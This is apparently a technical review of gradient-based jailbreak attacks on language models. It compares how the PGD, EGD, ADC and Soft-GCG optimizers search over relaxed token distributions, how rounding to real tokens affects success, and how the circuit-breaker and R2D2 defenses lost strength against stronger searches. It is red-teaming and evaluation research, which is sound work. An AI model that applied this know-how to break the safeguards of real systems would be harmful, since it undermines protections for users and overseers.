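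Part of the conclusion still holds. If EGD runs with a constant step size from a start with positive weights, the loss has a continuous gradient, and the distributions converge, then the limit is stationary. Suppose a token whose weight goes to zero had a lower gradient entry at the limit than a token that remains. The ratio of its weight to the other's would eventually grow at every step, so its weight couldn't go to zero. Two tokens that both remain must have equal gradient entries at the limit, or the ratio of their weights would keep changing.

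This argument doesn't show that the distributions converge. Ding and Toh (2025), in *On exploration of an interior mirror descent flow*, say it is an open question whether mirror descent reaches true stationary points in general constrained non-convex problems. For the continuous flow, they prove that the search leaves the neighborhood of a spurious point in finite time, and that if it converges, it converges to a true stationary point. That finite time can still be far longer than an attack's few hundred steps. Ding and Toh also propose random perturbations for cases where their conditions for avoiding spurious points fail.

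### How much delay should a real attack expect?

The number of steps EGD needs to recover a token grows only logarithmically as the token's starting weight shrinks. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision is about 10<sup>−38</sup>, and even from that weight *blue* would reach one half in about 875 entropic steps. Arithmetic with fewer bits could cause more trouble. The common 16-bit half-precision format has no positive number below about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, so a smaller weight can round to exactly zero, and EGD could never bring that token back.

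Attacks also tend to start from spread-out distributions. With equal weights on 65,000 tokens, the token with the lowest gradient entry becomes the most probable after one entropic step, although its probability may take another hundred or so steps to reach one half. Hu and colleagues start ADC from the softmax of Gaussian noise, which for a vocabulary of this size makes the largest weight roughly 70 times a typical one. With the example's step size and gradient gap, an entropic search from there would need a little over 40 steps to close that difference.

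A spread-out start doesn't help with tokens that become rare later. Suppose *red* and *blue* start level, the gradient favors *red* by 1 for 100 steps, and then changes at other positions make it favor *blue* by 1. With a step size of 0.1, the Euclidean search gives *red* all the weight within 10 steps and keeps it there. After the switch, *blue* draws level again in another 10 steps. The entropic search reduces *blue* to about 1 in 22,000 and needs 100 steps to undo this, because it adds up all past gradients. The Euclidean search loses that history at the edge of the simplex, which helps if the gradient has really changed but hurts if the change is only noise.

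Plain gradient descent on logits also needs 100 steps to recover, because with small steps it retraces its path. *Blue* falls only to about 6%, far from the extreme cases in the table. Pushing *blue* down to one in a million would take five million steps, as many as bringing it back. A delay that long therefore requires an unlucky start, much larger gradients early in the run, or a rule like ADC's that removes tokens.

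The available measurements suggest that EGD doesn't usually stall at a high loss. Biswas and colleagues report that the median loss over 50 requests came close to zero within 200 steps on each of their four datasets. However, the median could be close to zero even if almost half of the requests stalled, and these runs used Adam and the extra loss terms.

No published attack study seems to report how often discarded tokens later become favorable, or how many failed runs end near spurious stationary points. Checking both would take little compute. When an entropic run stops improving, the experimenter could compare the average gradient entry with the lowest one at each position, then take a few small Euclidean steps from the same relaxed prompt. If the gap is large and the loss falls immediately, the entropic search had stalled where improvement was still possible.

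## What is lost when distributions are rounded to tokens?

A search that never stalls still ends at a relaxed prompt, and rounding that prompt to real tokens can undo its success. In symbols, the rounding gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi)=\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{round}(\pi))-\mathcal{L}(\pi)$$

Here π stands for the distributions at all positions together.

### Why a good relaxed prompt can round to a bad one

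Suppose the loss at one position is the squared distance between the mixed embedding and the point (0.8, 0.7). With the toy embeddings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), the distribution (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) produces this point, so its relaxed loss is zero. Rounding to the most probable token gives *red*, with a loss of 1.93. *Blue* would have been better, at 1.13, but no single token comes close to the mixture's zero loss.

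How far rounding moves the embedding depends on the weight of the top token *j*:

$$e(j)-e(\pi)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\bigl(e(j)-e(k)\bigr)$$

The term for the top token is zero, so rounding moves the embedding by at most 1 − π<sub>j</sub> times the largest distance between two token embeddings. With a top weight of 0.9, the limit is a tenth of that distance. Over 20 positions, though, such moves can add up to two complete token swaps, and changing a few tokens is often enough to break an optimized prompt. Hu and colleagues similarly attribute the sharp rise in loss they saw after rounding to their dense optimized distributions, which were far from the nearest corner.

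A low loss is also easier to reach in the relaxed problem, because the relaxed set contains every real prompt as well as many points that match no real prompt. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tested an even looser relaxation on a harmless goal, making a model reply in German. With 20 freely adjustable embeddings as the suffix, the method succeeded on 29 of 30 prompts with one small model and 28 of 30 with another. The paper attributes the lower success of its token version to the discrete search. But free embeddings can leave the simplex, so some of their advantage may come from the larger allowed set.

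### Exact zeros remove tokens but don't choose one

The Euclidean projection sets small weights to exactly zero, while the entropic update only shrinks them. Suppose a search starts with equal weights on 65,000 tokens, and one token has a gradient entry 1 below all the others. With a step size of 0.1, the Euclidean search gives that token all the weight after 10 steps, but the entropic search needs 157 steps to give it 99%.

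That example has a single best token. In the earlier one, where a mixture has zero loss, the gradient at the mixture is zero and neither update changes it. Setting weights to exactly zero can eliminate tokens that don't help lower the loss, but it doesn't choose among tokens that lower the loss in combination. The entropic search is further from a single token because it keeps some weight on every token, but both geometries may need something besides the loss to push them toward one.

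The published attacks apply this pressure in four ways. Each changes where the search computes its next gradient, ideally to a point that behaves more like a real prompt. On its own, each leaves the most probable token unchanged, so the current distribution still rounds to the same tokens.

### PGD pushes distributions away from the center

Geisler and colleagues measure how spread out a distribution is by its Gini index, 1 − Σ π<sub>j</sub>². The index is 0 at a corner and 1 − 1/*k* for equal weights on *k* tokens. All distributions over the same *k* tokens with the same index lie at the same straight-line distance from the center *c*, where those tokens have equal weights. For a target index γ, that distance is

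$$r=\sqrt{1-\gamma-\tfrac1k}$$

If a distribution is too spread out, PGD moves it directly away from the center until it reaches this distance, then projects it back onto the simplex if any weight has become negative.

For example, the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a Gini index of 0.54. With a target of 0.3, the outward move gives about (0.787, 0.277, −0.064), and the simplex projection turns this into (0.755, 0.245, 0), whose index of 0.37 is still above the target. Applying both steps again, with only two tokens left, gives (0.816, 0.184, 0) and an index of 0.3. Geisler and colleagues accept this imprecision because the search repeats the projection at every step, and more elaborate versions did not improve their results.

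The test in the printed algorithm is reversed. As written, the algorithm leaves spread-out distributions unchanged and pulls concentrated ones back toward the center. The accompanying text describes the opposite purpose, so this is probably a misprint.

Geisler and colleagues plot, for one prompt, a fall from about 65,000 candidate tokens per position to about 10. This fall is weaker evidence about rounding than it may seem. If ten tokens have equal weights, the top weight is only 0.1, and a 20-token suffix with ten candidates per position still has 10<sup>20</sup> possible values.

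Their ablation on the open chat model Vicuna 7B is more informative. It also covers the adjustable mask that PGD uses to vary the suffix length by fading tokens in and out of the model's attention.

| Variable length | Gini projection | Mean cross-entropy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| Yes | No | 0.085 | 0.010 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.078 | 0.009 |

Only the last step, from 0.085 to 0.078, measures the effect of the Gini projection. The difference is smaller than either standard error, so it could easily be noise. Even the full drop from 0.092 to 0.078 raises the typical probability of the target only from about 91% to 92.5%. PGD thus did nearly as well with the simplex projection alone. This fits the idea that PGD mainly needs exact zeros, although the ablation results don't include the rounding gap or the token weights.

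### ADC keeps fewer tokens as the target gets closer

ADC ties the number of tokens it keeps at each position, *S*, to the search's progress:

$$S=\exp(\text{number of mispredicted target tokens})$$

With twelve errors, *S* is about 163,000, which exceeds the vocabulary size of 65,000 and so sets no limit. With five errors, each position can keep 148 tokens. With one error, the average is 2.7, so if there are 20 positions, 14 chosen at random keep three tokens and the other six keep two. With no errors, every position keeps one token and the relaxed prompt is a real prompt, so the rounding gap is zero. If this prompt causes new errors, *S* grows at the next step and the search can mix tokens again.

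Hu and colleagues define *S* inconsistently. They later write it as the exponential of the loss, and their worked example uses *S* = 1.2, which no whole number of errors can produce.

They also compared the adaptive rule with fixed limits. The table gives attack success rates.

| Tokens kept per position | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
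| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

This is the clearest evidence that the sparsity rule can determine whether the attack succeeds. On Llama 2, the success rate ranges from 0% to 96.2% when only this rule changes. On Vicuna, any rule that allows more than one token works almost equally well, so a test on that model alone would have suggested that the rule hardly matters. The fixed rules might do somewhat better with their own step sizes, but they would have to improve a great deal to close the gap.

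### EGD's two penalty terms pull in opposite directions

Biswas and colleagues tried PGD's Gini projection and, as they report in the conference version of their paper, found that the error from the relaxation remained large. They don't give figures. EGD instead adds two terms to the target loss *F*, with a shared coefficient τ that grows during the run:

$$F(\pi)-\tau H(\pi)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}$$

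*H* is the entropy, which for one position is −Σ π<sub>j</sub> ln π<sub>j</sub> up to a constant. The KL term compares the rounded distribution with the relaxed one. It equals −ln π<sub>max</sub> up to a constant, where π<sub>max</sub> is the largest weight. The KL term falls as the top token gains weight, so it favors sparsity.

The entropy term instead favors spreading the weights out, because entropy is highest when they are equal and the search minimizes a loss from which entropy is subtracted. Biswas and colleagues correctly say in their method section that the term encourages smoother distributions, but in their ablation section they credit both terms with producing sparsity.

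Because the coefficients are equal, the entropy term more than cancels the KL term. The table leaves out the constants and the factor τ, and lower totals are better.

| Distribution | Entropy term | KL term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | −0.898 | 0.511 | −0.387 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | −0.394 | 0.105 | −0.289 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A real token gets the worst possible score with any vocabulary. Entropy is the weighted average of −ln π<sub>j</sub>, and none of these values is below −ln π<sub>max</sub>. The total, −ln π<sub>max</sub> minus the entropy, therefore can't be positive, and it reaches its maximum of zero when one token has all the weight. For 65,000 tokens, the total is lowest when the top token has about 11% of the weight and the others share the rest equally.

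Yet Biswas and colleagues measured the effect they wanted. On Llama 2, the largest token probability at each suffix position, averaged over 50 requests, was clearly higher with the two terms than without them. The formula can explain part of this. A random start over tens of thousands of tokens usually gives even the top token far less than 11%, so at first the combined terms push its weight up, but they can't by themselves push it close to 1. The code might also use the opposite sign for the entropy term, which would make both terms favor real tokens. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it only compares using both terms with using neither. It also measures only the probabilities, so it doesn't show how much the terms reduce the rounding gap or whether they make the attack succeed more often.

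### Lower temperatures make samples sparse

GBDA and Soft-GCG rely on temperature for sparsity. Ignoring the Gumbel noise they add, a temperature *T* raises each weight to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At *T* = 0.5, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), and at *T* = 0.1, the weight on *red* rises from 0.6 to about 0.999.

With the noise, the favored token varies from sample to sample. In this example, it is *red* in 60% of samples, *green* in 30% and *blue* in 10%. The prompt the model receives at each step therefore often differs from the rounded prompt. If the top token has a weight of 0.9 at each of 20 positions, only about 12% of samples match the rounded prompt at every position. The average loss over the samples could be low even if the loss for the rounded prompt is high.

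Cakar and colleagues lower the temperature either steadily or in three phases. They expect this to leave only a small gap, but they don't measure it. Their indirect evidence is that finishing a run with GCG steps brought no improvement over Soft-GCG alone. This could mean that rounding did little damage, or that GCG had too few steps to repair it.

### Pressure away from the corners can help too

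A related experiment suggests that the sign of EGD's entropy term could be useful, though it may look like a mistake. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino et al., 2025) presents SODA, a method for recovering a prompt from a model's output. The right prompt is known to exist, so every failure is a failure of the search. SODA runs Adam on softmax logits and shrinks all the logits toward zero at each step, which makes the distributions more even.

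In the pure entropic update, EGD's entropy term has the same form as multiplying logits by a constant below one. Both raise each weight to a power below one before rescaling, and for the entropy term that power is 1 − ητ.

On a very small language model, SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random prompts of up to ten tokens. Without the shrinking, it recovered 20.0%. SODA also periodically resets Adam's running averages and omits Adam's usual correction for starting those averages at zero. Recovery fell to 44.2% without the resets and to 45.5% with the correction restored. With none of the three changes, the softmax search recovered 23.4%, about the same as a search over embeddings, at 24.6%. The choice of variable alone therefore made almost no difference, and adding the three changes to the softmax search more than tripled its recovery rate.

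One likely reason shrinking helps is that it keeps the search from settling too early on the wrong tokens. It may help less in an attack, because the target loss may be lowest at a mixture of tokens rather than at a real prompt. Skapars and colleagues, by contrast, use a loss that is meant to be zero only at the original prompt.

### Geometry and sparsity device come as a package

| Attack | Geometry | Pressure toward single tokens |
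|---|---|---|
| PGD | Euclidean | Exact zeros from the simplex projection, plus the Gini projection |
| ADC | Euclidean steps, without a true projection | A cap on the number of tokens, set by the errors on the target |
| EGD | Entropic | KL term, opposed by the entropy term |
| Soft-GCG | Straight-line distance between logits | Falling temperature |

Any two of these attacks differ in their sparsity device, their other settings, or both, so a difference in success between PGD and EGD can't be attributed to the geometry alone. Swapping sparsity devices between attacks isn't straightforward. PGD's projections and ADC's cap create exact zeros, and EGD's entropic update can never restore a token once its weight is zero. EGD's entropy term is hard to use in PGD because its gradient is infinite at a weight of zero.

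A cleaner comparison could use the KL term without the entropy term in both updates. The KL term works in either geometry because its gradient depends only on the largest weight. Recording the relaxed and rounded losses at every step would then show whether one geometry leads to better relaxed prompts or only to a smaller increase in loss when they are rounded.

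## Do attack comparisons show that one geometry is better?

Each paper that introduces a new attack on relaxed prompts reports that the new attack beats older ones. PGD beat GCG and GBDA in 2024, EGD beat PGD and GCG in 2025, and Soft-GCG beat GCG in 2026. These results are only weak evidence for ranking the entropic update first, the Euclidean update second and GBDA's steps on logits last, because the attacks differ in much more than geometry and several of the gaps are small for the number of requests tested.

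### The reported success rates

Geisler and colleagues ran three attacks on Vicuna 1.3 7B, with 100 requests and string matching as the judge. After 60 seconds per request, PGD had succeeded on 87%, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel, and its time per request is the total time divided by 25. By this measure, 60 seconds allowed about 1,700 steps of PGD but only 18 of GCG. Each GCG step swaps one token, so 18 steps are too few to replace every token of a 20-token suffix. GCG still succeeded on 83% of requests, which suggests that Vicuna 1.3 was an easy target under this judge, leaving little room for a better attack to stand out.

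Biswas and colleagues used a stricter test. They took 50 requests from each of four datasets, generated one reply per request, and counted a success only if two automatic judges both classified the reply as harmful. The table gives their success rates on five models and a rough 95% interval for EGD's lead over PGD, in percentage points.

| Model | EGD | PGD | GCG | EGD's lead over PGD | 95% interval |
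|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 20.5% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 12 | 5 to 19 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 31.5% | 29.5% | 25.5% | 2 | −7 to 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 14 | 4 to 24 |
| Falcon 7B | 50.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 25.5 | 16 to 35 |
| MPT 7B | 45.5% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 21 | 12 to 30 |

The paper gives no intervals. These come from the usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two rates,

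$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

with *n* = 200. For Llama 2, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side.

The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, although both attacks were tested on the same requests. A better analysis would count the requests that only one attack broke, but the published totals only limit that number to a range. On Llama 2, EGD broke 41 requests and PGD broke 17. Even if the two attacks broke no requests in common, which is the worst case for EGD, the interval would still start above 4 points.

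The Vicuna results don't show that EGD is a better attack than PGD, even on the assumption most favorable to EGD. EGD broke three more requests than PGD in each of two datasets, the same number in a third and two fewer in the fourth, so the two attacks must have disagreed on at least eight requests. If they disagreed on exactly eight, six were broken only by EGD and two only by PGD. Eight flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 29% of the time. Any further disagreements would make the evidence weaker.

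One attack may still be better than the other on Vicuna. With 200 requests and success rates near 30%, the difference must be at least about 13 percentage points for a comparison like this to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 5-point difference as reliably would take nearly 1,400 requests per attack, or somewhat fewer with a paired analysis.

EGD's lead over GCG is smaller, between 2.5 and 10.5 points, and by the same formula only the lead on Mistral is clearly above zero. In the 2024 comparison, PGD leads GCG by 4 points, with an interval from −6 to 14, and GBDA by 47 points, with an interval from 35 to 59. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain GBDA's low score or, except on Vicuna, EGD's lead over PGD.

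### How the judge changes the gaps

In the conference version of their paper, Biswas and colleagues also report results for a stricter test, in which one judge's harm score must exceed 10 instead of 5. EGD's lead over PGD shrinks from 12 to 7.5 points on Llama 2 but grows from 2 to 7 points on Vicuna. On MPT, GCG overtakes EGD, 42% to 39%.

The change on Vicuna happens because PGD loses 22 of its 59 successes under the stricter threshold, while EGD loses 12 of its 63. PGD's suffixes seem to have produced more moderately harmful replies, so the size of EGD's advantage on this model depends on whether those replies count as successes.

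String matching is even less informative. Cakar and colleagues scored Llama 2's replies to harmful requests with string matching and two trained classifiers. String matching counted 39% of the replies as harmful with no suffix and 76% with a suffix that GCG had optimized for 200 steps. Both classifiers counted none as harmful in either case. In this experiment, GCG changed the wording of the replies without making the model comply.

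Cakar and colleagues compare Soft-GCG with GCG using string matching alone, a limitation they acknowledge. They found Soft-GCG at least as successful as GCG on Llama 2. Because GCG requires so much computation, they optimized only one suffix per configuration in their main runs and tested it on the whole set of requests. Testing one suffix on hundreds of requests measures that suffix's success precisely but gives little evidence of how well another suffix from the same attack would do.

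Such differences in method make comparisons of success rates across papers unreliable. For GCG on Llama 2, Zou and colleagues reported 88% after enough steps, Biswas and colleagues reported 13.5%, and Nguyen and colleagues reported between 4% and 34% depending on the judge. Hu and colleagues' 96.2% for ADC on the same model is higher than all of these, but the GCG results alone span 84 points. An experimenter has to run both attacks under the same conditions to tell whether ADC beats GCG on an undefended model.

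### What differs besides the geometry

Biswas and colleagues ran EGD and PGD with the same requests, judges, suffix length, kind of random start and hardware. Both attacks used Adam with the same constants. The remaining differences are listed below.

| | PGD as tested | EGD as tested | Which attack this probably helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A new version by EGD's authors | The authors' own | EGD |
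| Choice of step size | No search described | The value that worked best in most settings | EGD |
| Number of steps | Same as EGD | A few hundred, after which EGD's loss levels off | EGD |
| Step size during the run | Decreasing | Constant | Unclear |
| Pressure toward single tokens | Gini projection in the original | Entropy and KL terms | Unclear |
| Response to a stall | Return to the best prompt so far in the original | None described | PGD, if the new version includes it |

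Biswas and colleagues had no public code for PGD, so they wrote their own from Geisler and colleagues' description. Reimplementing an attack is a common source of error. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that public libraries often contain attacks that someone has rewritten without checking them against the original code, which can weaken an attack without anyone noticing. The published PGD settings include the step size and Adam but not the Gini projection, so readers can't tell how strongly the new version applied it.

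The results give some reason to suspect that poor settings weakened PGD in Biswas and colleagues' experiments on models other than Vicuna. In Geisler and colleagues' experiments, PGD was at least as effective as GCG and took less time, including on Falcon-7B-Instruct. On that same model, Biswas and colleagues' PGD succeeded about half as often as GCG, and EGD had its largest lead over PGD. EGD's lead was smallest on Vicuna, and Geisler and colleagues had tuned PGD on an earlier version of that model. These results don't prove that poor settings were the cause, because the two papers measured success differently and gave GCG very different amounts of computing.

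EGD's step size is ten times PGD's, but the two aren't directly comparable because they have different units. PGD's step size is a change in a token's weight, and EGD's is a change in the logarithm of the weight. Suppose the search starts from equal weights on Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, and the gradient entry is always negative for one token and positive for all others. Adam then reduces every entry to its sign. At the published step sizes, the favored token reaches a weight of one half after about 25 PGD steps, if PGD's step size stays at its starting value, and after about 52 EGD steps. PGD is therefore faster in this simple case, despite its smaller step size. The comparison could still be unfair if more effort went into choosing one step size than the other.

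The equal number of steps is a more plausible disadvantage for PGD. Biswas and colleagues stopped after a few hundred steps because the loss had levelled off, but the loss curves they show are for EGD. Geisler and colleagues observed that PGD can take many steps to find a better prompt, and they allowed it about 1,700 steps in their 60-second results.

Both attacks use Adam, which changes the geometry of each. Even a fair comparison of these programs would therefore show only which attack is better with Adam, and the result could change without it.

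The lack of repeated runs matters if all the requests shared one random start. A lucky or unlucky start could then have shifted the whole column for a model, and only repeated runs with different starts would reveal it. If each request had its own random start, the intervals above already include most of this variation.

### Speedups that don't come from geometry

When attacks run for the same number of steps, GCG uses far more computing than PGD or EGD. Computing a gradient takes about as much work as three ordinary runs of the model, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. PGD and EGD need one gradient and one check of the rounded prompt per step, equivalent to four runs. GCG, with the 512 candidates per step that Biswas and colleagues allowed, needs one gradient and 512 checks, equivalent to 515 runs. GCG therefore got nearly 130 times as much computing as EGD in their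 comparison, which makes EGD's small lead over GCG more impressive and PGD's deficit weaker evidence against PGD.

The number of model runs also explains Soft-GCG's speed. Cakar and colleagues report that it finished in 2.5 minutes where GCG took 81, which they give as a 33-fold speedup. In shorter runs of 500 steps, the speedup was about 43-fold. In their sweep experiments, GCG tested 128 candidates per step, which takes 131 model runs including the gradient. Soft-GCG computes one gradient per step, which takes three. The ratio is 43.7, almost exactly the speedup in the shorter runs.

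Any attack that follows the gradient without testing candidates would gain about as much speed. PGD and EGD would gain slightly less because they also check a rounded prompt at every step. The speedup is useful to anyone running these attacks, but it would be evidence for measuring distance between logits only if Soft-GCG needed fewer steps than PGD or EGD, and Cakar and colleagues did not run either one.

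### A benchmark with equal computing

*Claudini* (2026) comes closer to a neutral test. It mainly studies whether AI agents can write better attack algorithms, but it also implements 33 existing attacks as baselines and runs them under a fixed computing budget. It classifies eight of these as continuous relaxations: GBDA, PEZ, PGD, ADC, EGD, COLD-Attack (which takes noisy gradient steps on logits), Reg-Relax (a regularized relaxation) and a version of PGD that maximizes a reward for the model's replies.

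In this task, each attack searches for a 15-token suffix that makes the model output ten randomly chosen tokens. The score is the target loss of the real, rounded suffix, so no judge is needed. The benchmark also removes parts of the attacks that only make sense for jailbreaking. For example, PGD by default gives the first target token five times the weight of the others, but *Claudini* sets all the weights equal.

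Each attack has a budget of 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations. For a model with seven billion parameters, that allows roughly 550 steps of GCG or 70,000 steps of PGD, not counting chat-format tokens. PGD gets far more steps here than in either earlier comparison.

The table gives the average loss across five models on targets not used to develop or tune the attacks. Lower is better.

| Attack | What it changes | Llama 2-7B | Gemma 2-2B | Average | Average after tuning |
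|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Whole tokens | 4.15 | 1.78 | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| PGD | Token weights | 3.54 | 1.88 | 4.44 | Not reported |
| ADC | Token weights | 6.63 | 0.27 | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| GBDA | Logits | 12.15 | 7.08 | 11.01 | Not reported |
| PEZ | Embeddings | 10.86 | 3.66 | 11.21 | Not reported |
| COLD-Attack | Logits | 14.61 | 18.14 | 17.77 | Not reported |

With default settings, GCG, PGD and ADC are effectively tied. Their average losses differ by 0.04, while the loss for one attack on one model typically varies by 1 to 3 across targets. In the full ranking of 33 entries, they are eighth, ninth and tenth, behind seven variants of discrete search. GBDA and PEZ are 24th and 25th, and Reg-Relax and COLD-Attack are last. The three tied attacks have an average loss of about 4.4, which corresponds to a target probability of about 1% at best, so none of them does well on average, although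 ADC nearly solves the task on Gemma 2-2B.

The benchmark lists EGD among its attacks, but its table of results omits both EGD and the reward-based version of PGD. The results therefore don't show how the Euclidean and entropic updates compare with equal compute.

The tie disappears after tuning. On Qwen 2.5-7B, 25 of the attacks were tuned using 100 trials of an automatic search for better settings, and the 12 best tuned attacks were then tested on all five models. GCG improved on every model, and its average loss fell to 3.26, about the same as the best untuned attacks. ADC's loss fell from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen but rose on the other four models, including from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama 2. ADC is the only relaxation among the 12 tuned attacks with reported results.

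The contrast may arise because GCG uses the gradient only to rank tokens, so multiplying every gradient entry by ten would not change its shortlist. ADC takes gradient steps with momentum but without Adam, so the same change would make its steps ten times as long, and a step size that suits one model may be wrong for another. PGD and EGD are probably less sensitive to the gradient's scale because Adam removes most of it.

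*Claudini* warns that comparisons with untuned attacks risk overstating a new method's novelty. It urges researchers either to compare their method with attacks tuned by AI agents or to tune their own method the same way. But tuning on a single model can also mislead. On Llama 2, ADC would look much worse with settings tuned on Qwen than with its defaults.

### How much can geometry explain?

No published study of adversarial prompts seems to change only the mirror map, and none seems to compare PGD and EGD directly on a model released in 2025 or 2026. All five models in the EGD comparison date from 2023 or 2024. Biswas and colleagues tested some newer commercial models, but only with suffixes optimized on other models, and with limited success.

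The tests on newer models in this literature can't show whether one geometry is better. Cakar and colleagues tested Soft-GCG on Gemma 3, a 2025 model family, but ran no other attack for comparison. Judged by string matching, Soft-GCG succeeded 58% of the time on the one-billion-parameter model, 34% on the four-billion model and never on the twelve-billion model. *Claudini* includes an attack on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The three existing attacks in its results table all search over discrete tokens, and the best of them succeeded 48% of the time.

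There is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong with GBDA, which takes steps on logits. It lost badly to PGD in both Geisler and colleagues' experiments and *Claudini*, which used different tasks, models and measures of success. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of PGD's gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. Their ablation partly supports this, since PGD did nearly as well without the Gini projection and the adjustable length. They also gave GBDA as many tuning trials as PGD, and the same number again for a version with a falling temperature.

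But "relaxation" here covers more than geometry. GBDA adds random noise at every step and can't set a weight to exactly zero. COLD-Attack, the other method in *Claudini* that optimizes logits, also adds noise. Soft-GCG has the same geometry and noise as GBDA, yet it did about as well as GCG on Llama 2. In *Claudini*, GBDA's loss on that model is almost three times GCG's. If Soft-GCG's result holds with a better judge and more than one suffix, logit geometry can't be the main reason GBDA fails. Geometry could still contribute, because plain gradient descent on logits moves low-weight tokens slowly, though the use of Adam makes this less likely to matter.

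Only one set of measurements compares the entropic update with the Euclidean one, and it comes from the inventors of one of the attacks. With the code and settings they used, EGD beat PGD on four of five older models and led by about 15 points on average across all five. Geometry might account for all of this lead or none of it. It might even work against EGD, if PGD would have won with better code and settings.

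Attacks with the same geometry can also differ widely. PGD and ADC both take Euclidean steps on token weights, but ADC's loss is 3.1 higher than PGD's on Llama 2 and 1.6 lower on Gemma 2-2B. PGD and GCG use different geometries, yet their losses differ by at most 0.6 on Llama 2 and 0.1 on Gemma 2-2B. When Hu and colleagues changed only ADC's rule for discarding tokens and kept its geometry, its success rate on Llama 2 ranged from 0% to 96.2%. EGD leads PGD by 12 points on that model, but the two attacks differ in how they discourage mixtures of tokens as well as in geometry.

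## Have defenses looked strong only because of the optimizer used?

A defense gets credit whenever an attack fails, even if a better search would have succeeded. At least one prominent defense lost all of its measured strength against one kind of attack when other researchers improved the search, but they changed several things at once, so the loss cannot be attributed to geometry alone. For other defenses, the evidence that the choice of attack matters is clearer than the evidence that geometry does.

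### Circuit breakers under a stronger attack

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a defense that retrains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text points in a direction unrelated to the original one, while its activity on ordinary text stays nearly the same. They argue that this should work against any attack, because a harmful answer depends on the same internal activity however the attacker obtains it.

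One of the nine test attacks optimizes a prompt's embeddings directly, without converting them back to tokens. It succeeded on 15.7% of requests to a defended Mistral 7B and 9.6% of requests to a defended Llama 3 8B. The attack could clearly break models, since it succeeded on 92.1% and 80.4% of requests to the same models without the defense.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reran this attack with three changes. They replaced plain gradient descent with signed gradient descent. They started from a meaningful instruction instead of one repeated character, because starting from the repeated character made the models produce the target opening and then keep repeating that character. They also generated a reply after every five steps, for a total of 20 per request, and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful.

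| Attack on the defended model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Signed gradient and new start | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies judged | 100% | 100% |

Judging 20 replies gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, it would flag at least one of 20 harmless replies about a third of the time. Schwinn and Geisler therefore read 20 of the replies that the judge had flagged as harmful. They found one error, on a request for which several other replies really were harmful. The 100% may be slightly too high, but judge errors can't explain most of it.

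The share due to geometry is unknown because Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimizer and the starting point together, testing only two of the four possible combinations. The problem with the old starting point also had little to do with geometry. The search had already reached the target opening, and the target loss was no longer a good proxy for harm.

Changing the optimizer changed the step length as well as the geometry. Schwinn and Geisler kept the original learning rate, but the length of a plain gradient step is the learning rate times the length of the gradient, while a signed step moves every coordinate by the full learning rate. An embedding in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so each signed step is 64 times the learning rate, however small the gradient. If the gradient has a length of 1, signed steps are 64 times as long as plain ones, and if the defense shrinks it to 0.01, they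 are 6,400 times as long. Schwinn and Geisler found the original attack very sensitive to the learning rate, so longer steps may account for much of the gain. A test of geometry would compare signed steps with plain gradient steps of the same length, from both starts.

The result is also limited evidence about prompts that a user could type, because the attack moves embeddings freely. It reached 100% success on undefended Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral models too, so at full strength it no longer distinguishes defended models from undefended ones. Zou, Phan and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests to the defended Llama 3, and the new result neither confirms nor refutes that figure. It does refute the claim of robustness to embedding attacks, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats it as part of the standard that new defenses of this type have to meet.

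An attack that works well on an undefended model can still make a defense look stronger than it is. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares two ways of choosing one of nine attacks for each harmful behavior, by the risk score before a rerouting defense is switched on or by the score that remains afterwards. On Gemma 3, the attacks chosen by the first method fell from 0.97 to 0.57 under the defense, an apparent reduction of about 42%. The attacks chosen by the second method still scored 0.87 under the defense, only 11% below 0.97. Gemma 4 showed the same pattern, with apparent reductions of 46% and 28%. The scores come from replies not used to choose the attacks, so lucky picks don't explain the difference.

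More generally, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 defenses and found none that held up against attacks adapted to it.

### R2D2 and the attack it was trained on

HarmBench, which provides a standard set of harmful test requests, also introduced R2D2, a version of the open model Zephyr 7B trained to resist GCG. Its training repeatedly generated new GCG suffixes and taught the model to refuse requests containing them. Hu and colleagues compared their attack, ADC, with HarmBench's published results for other attacks on 200 requests.

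| Attack | What it searches over | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Token swaps | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| AutoPrompt | Token swaps | 79.5% | 0.0% |
| ADC | Token weights | 100% | 26.5% |
| PAIR | Rewordings by a language model | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | Rewordings by a language model | 83.0% | 76.5% |

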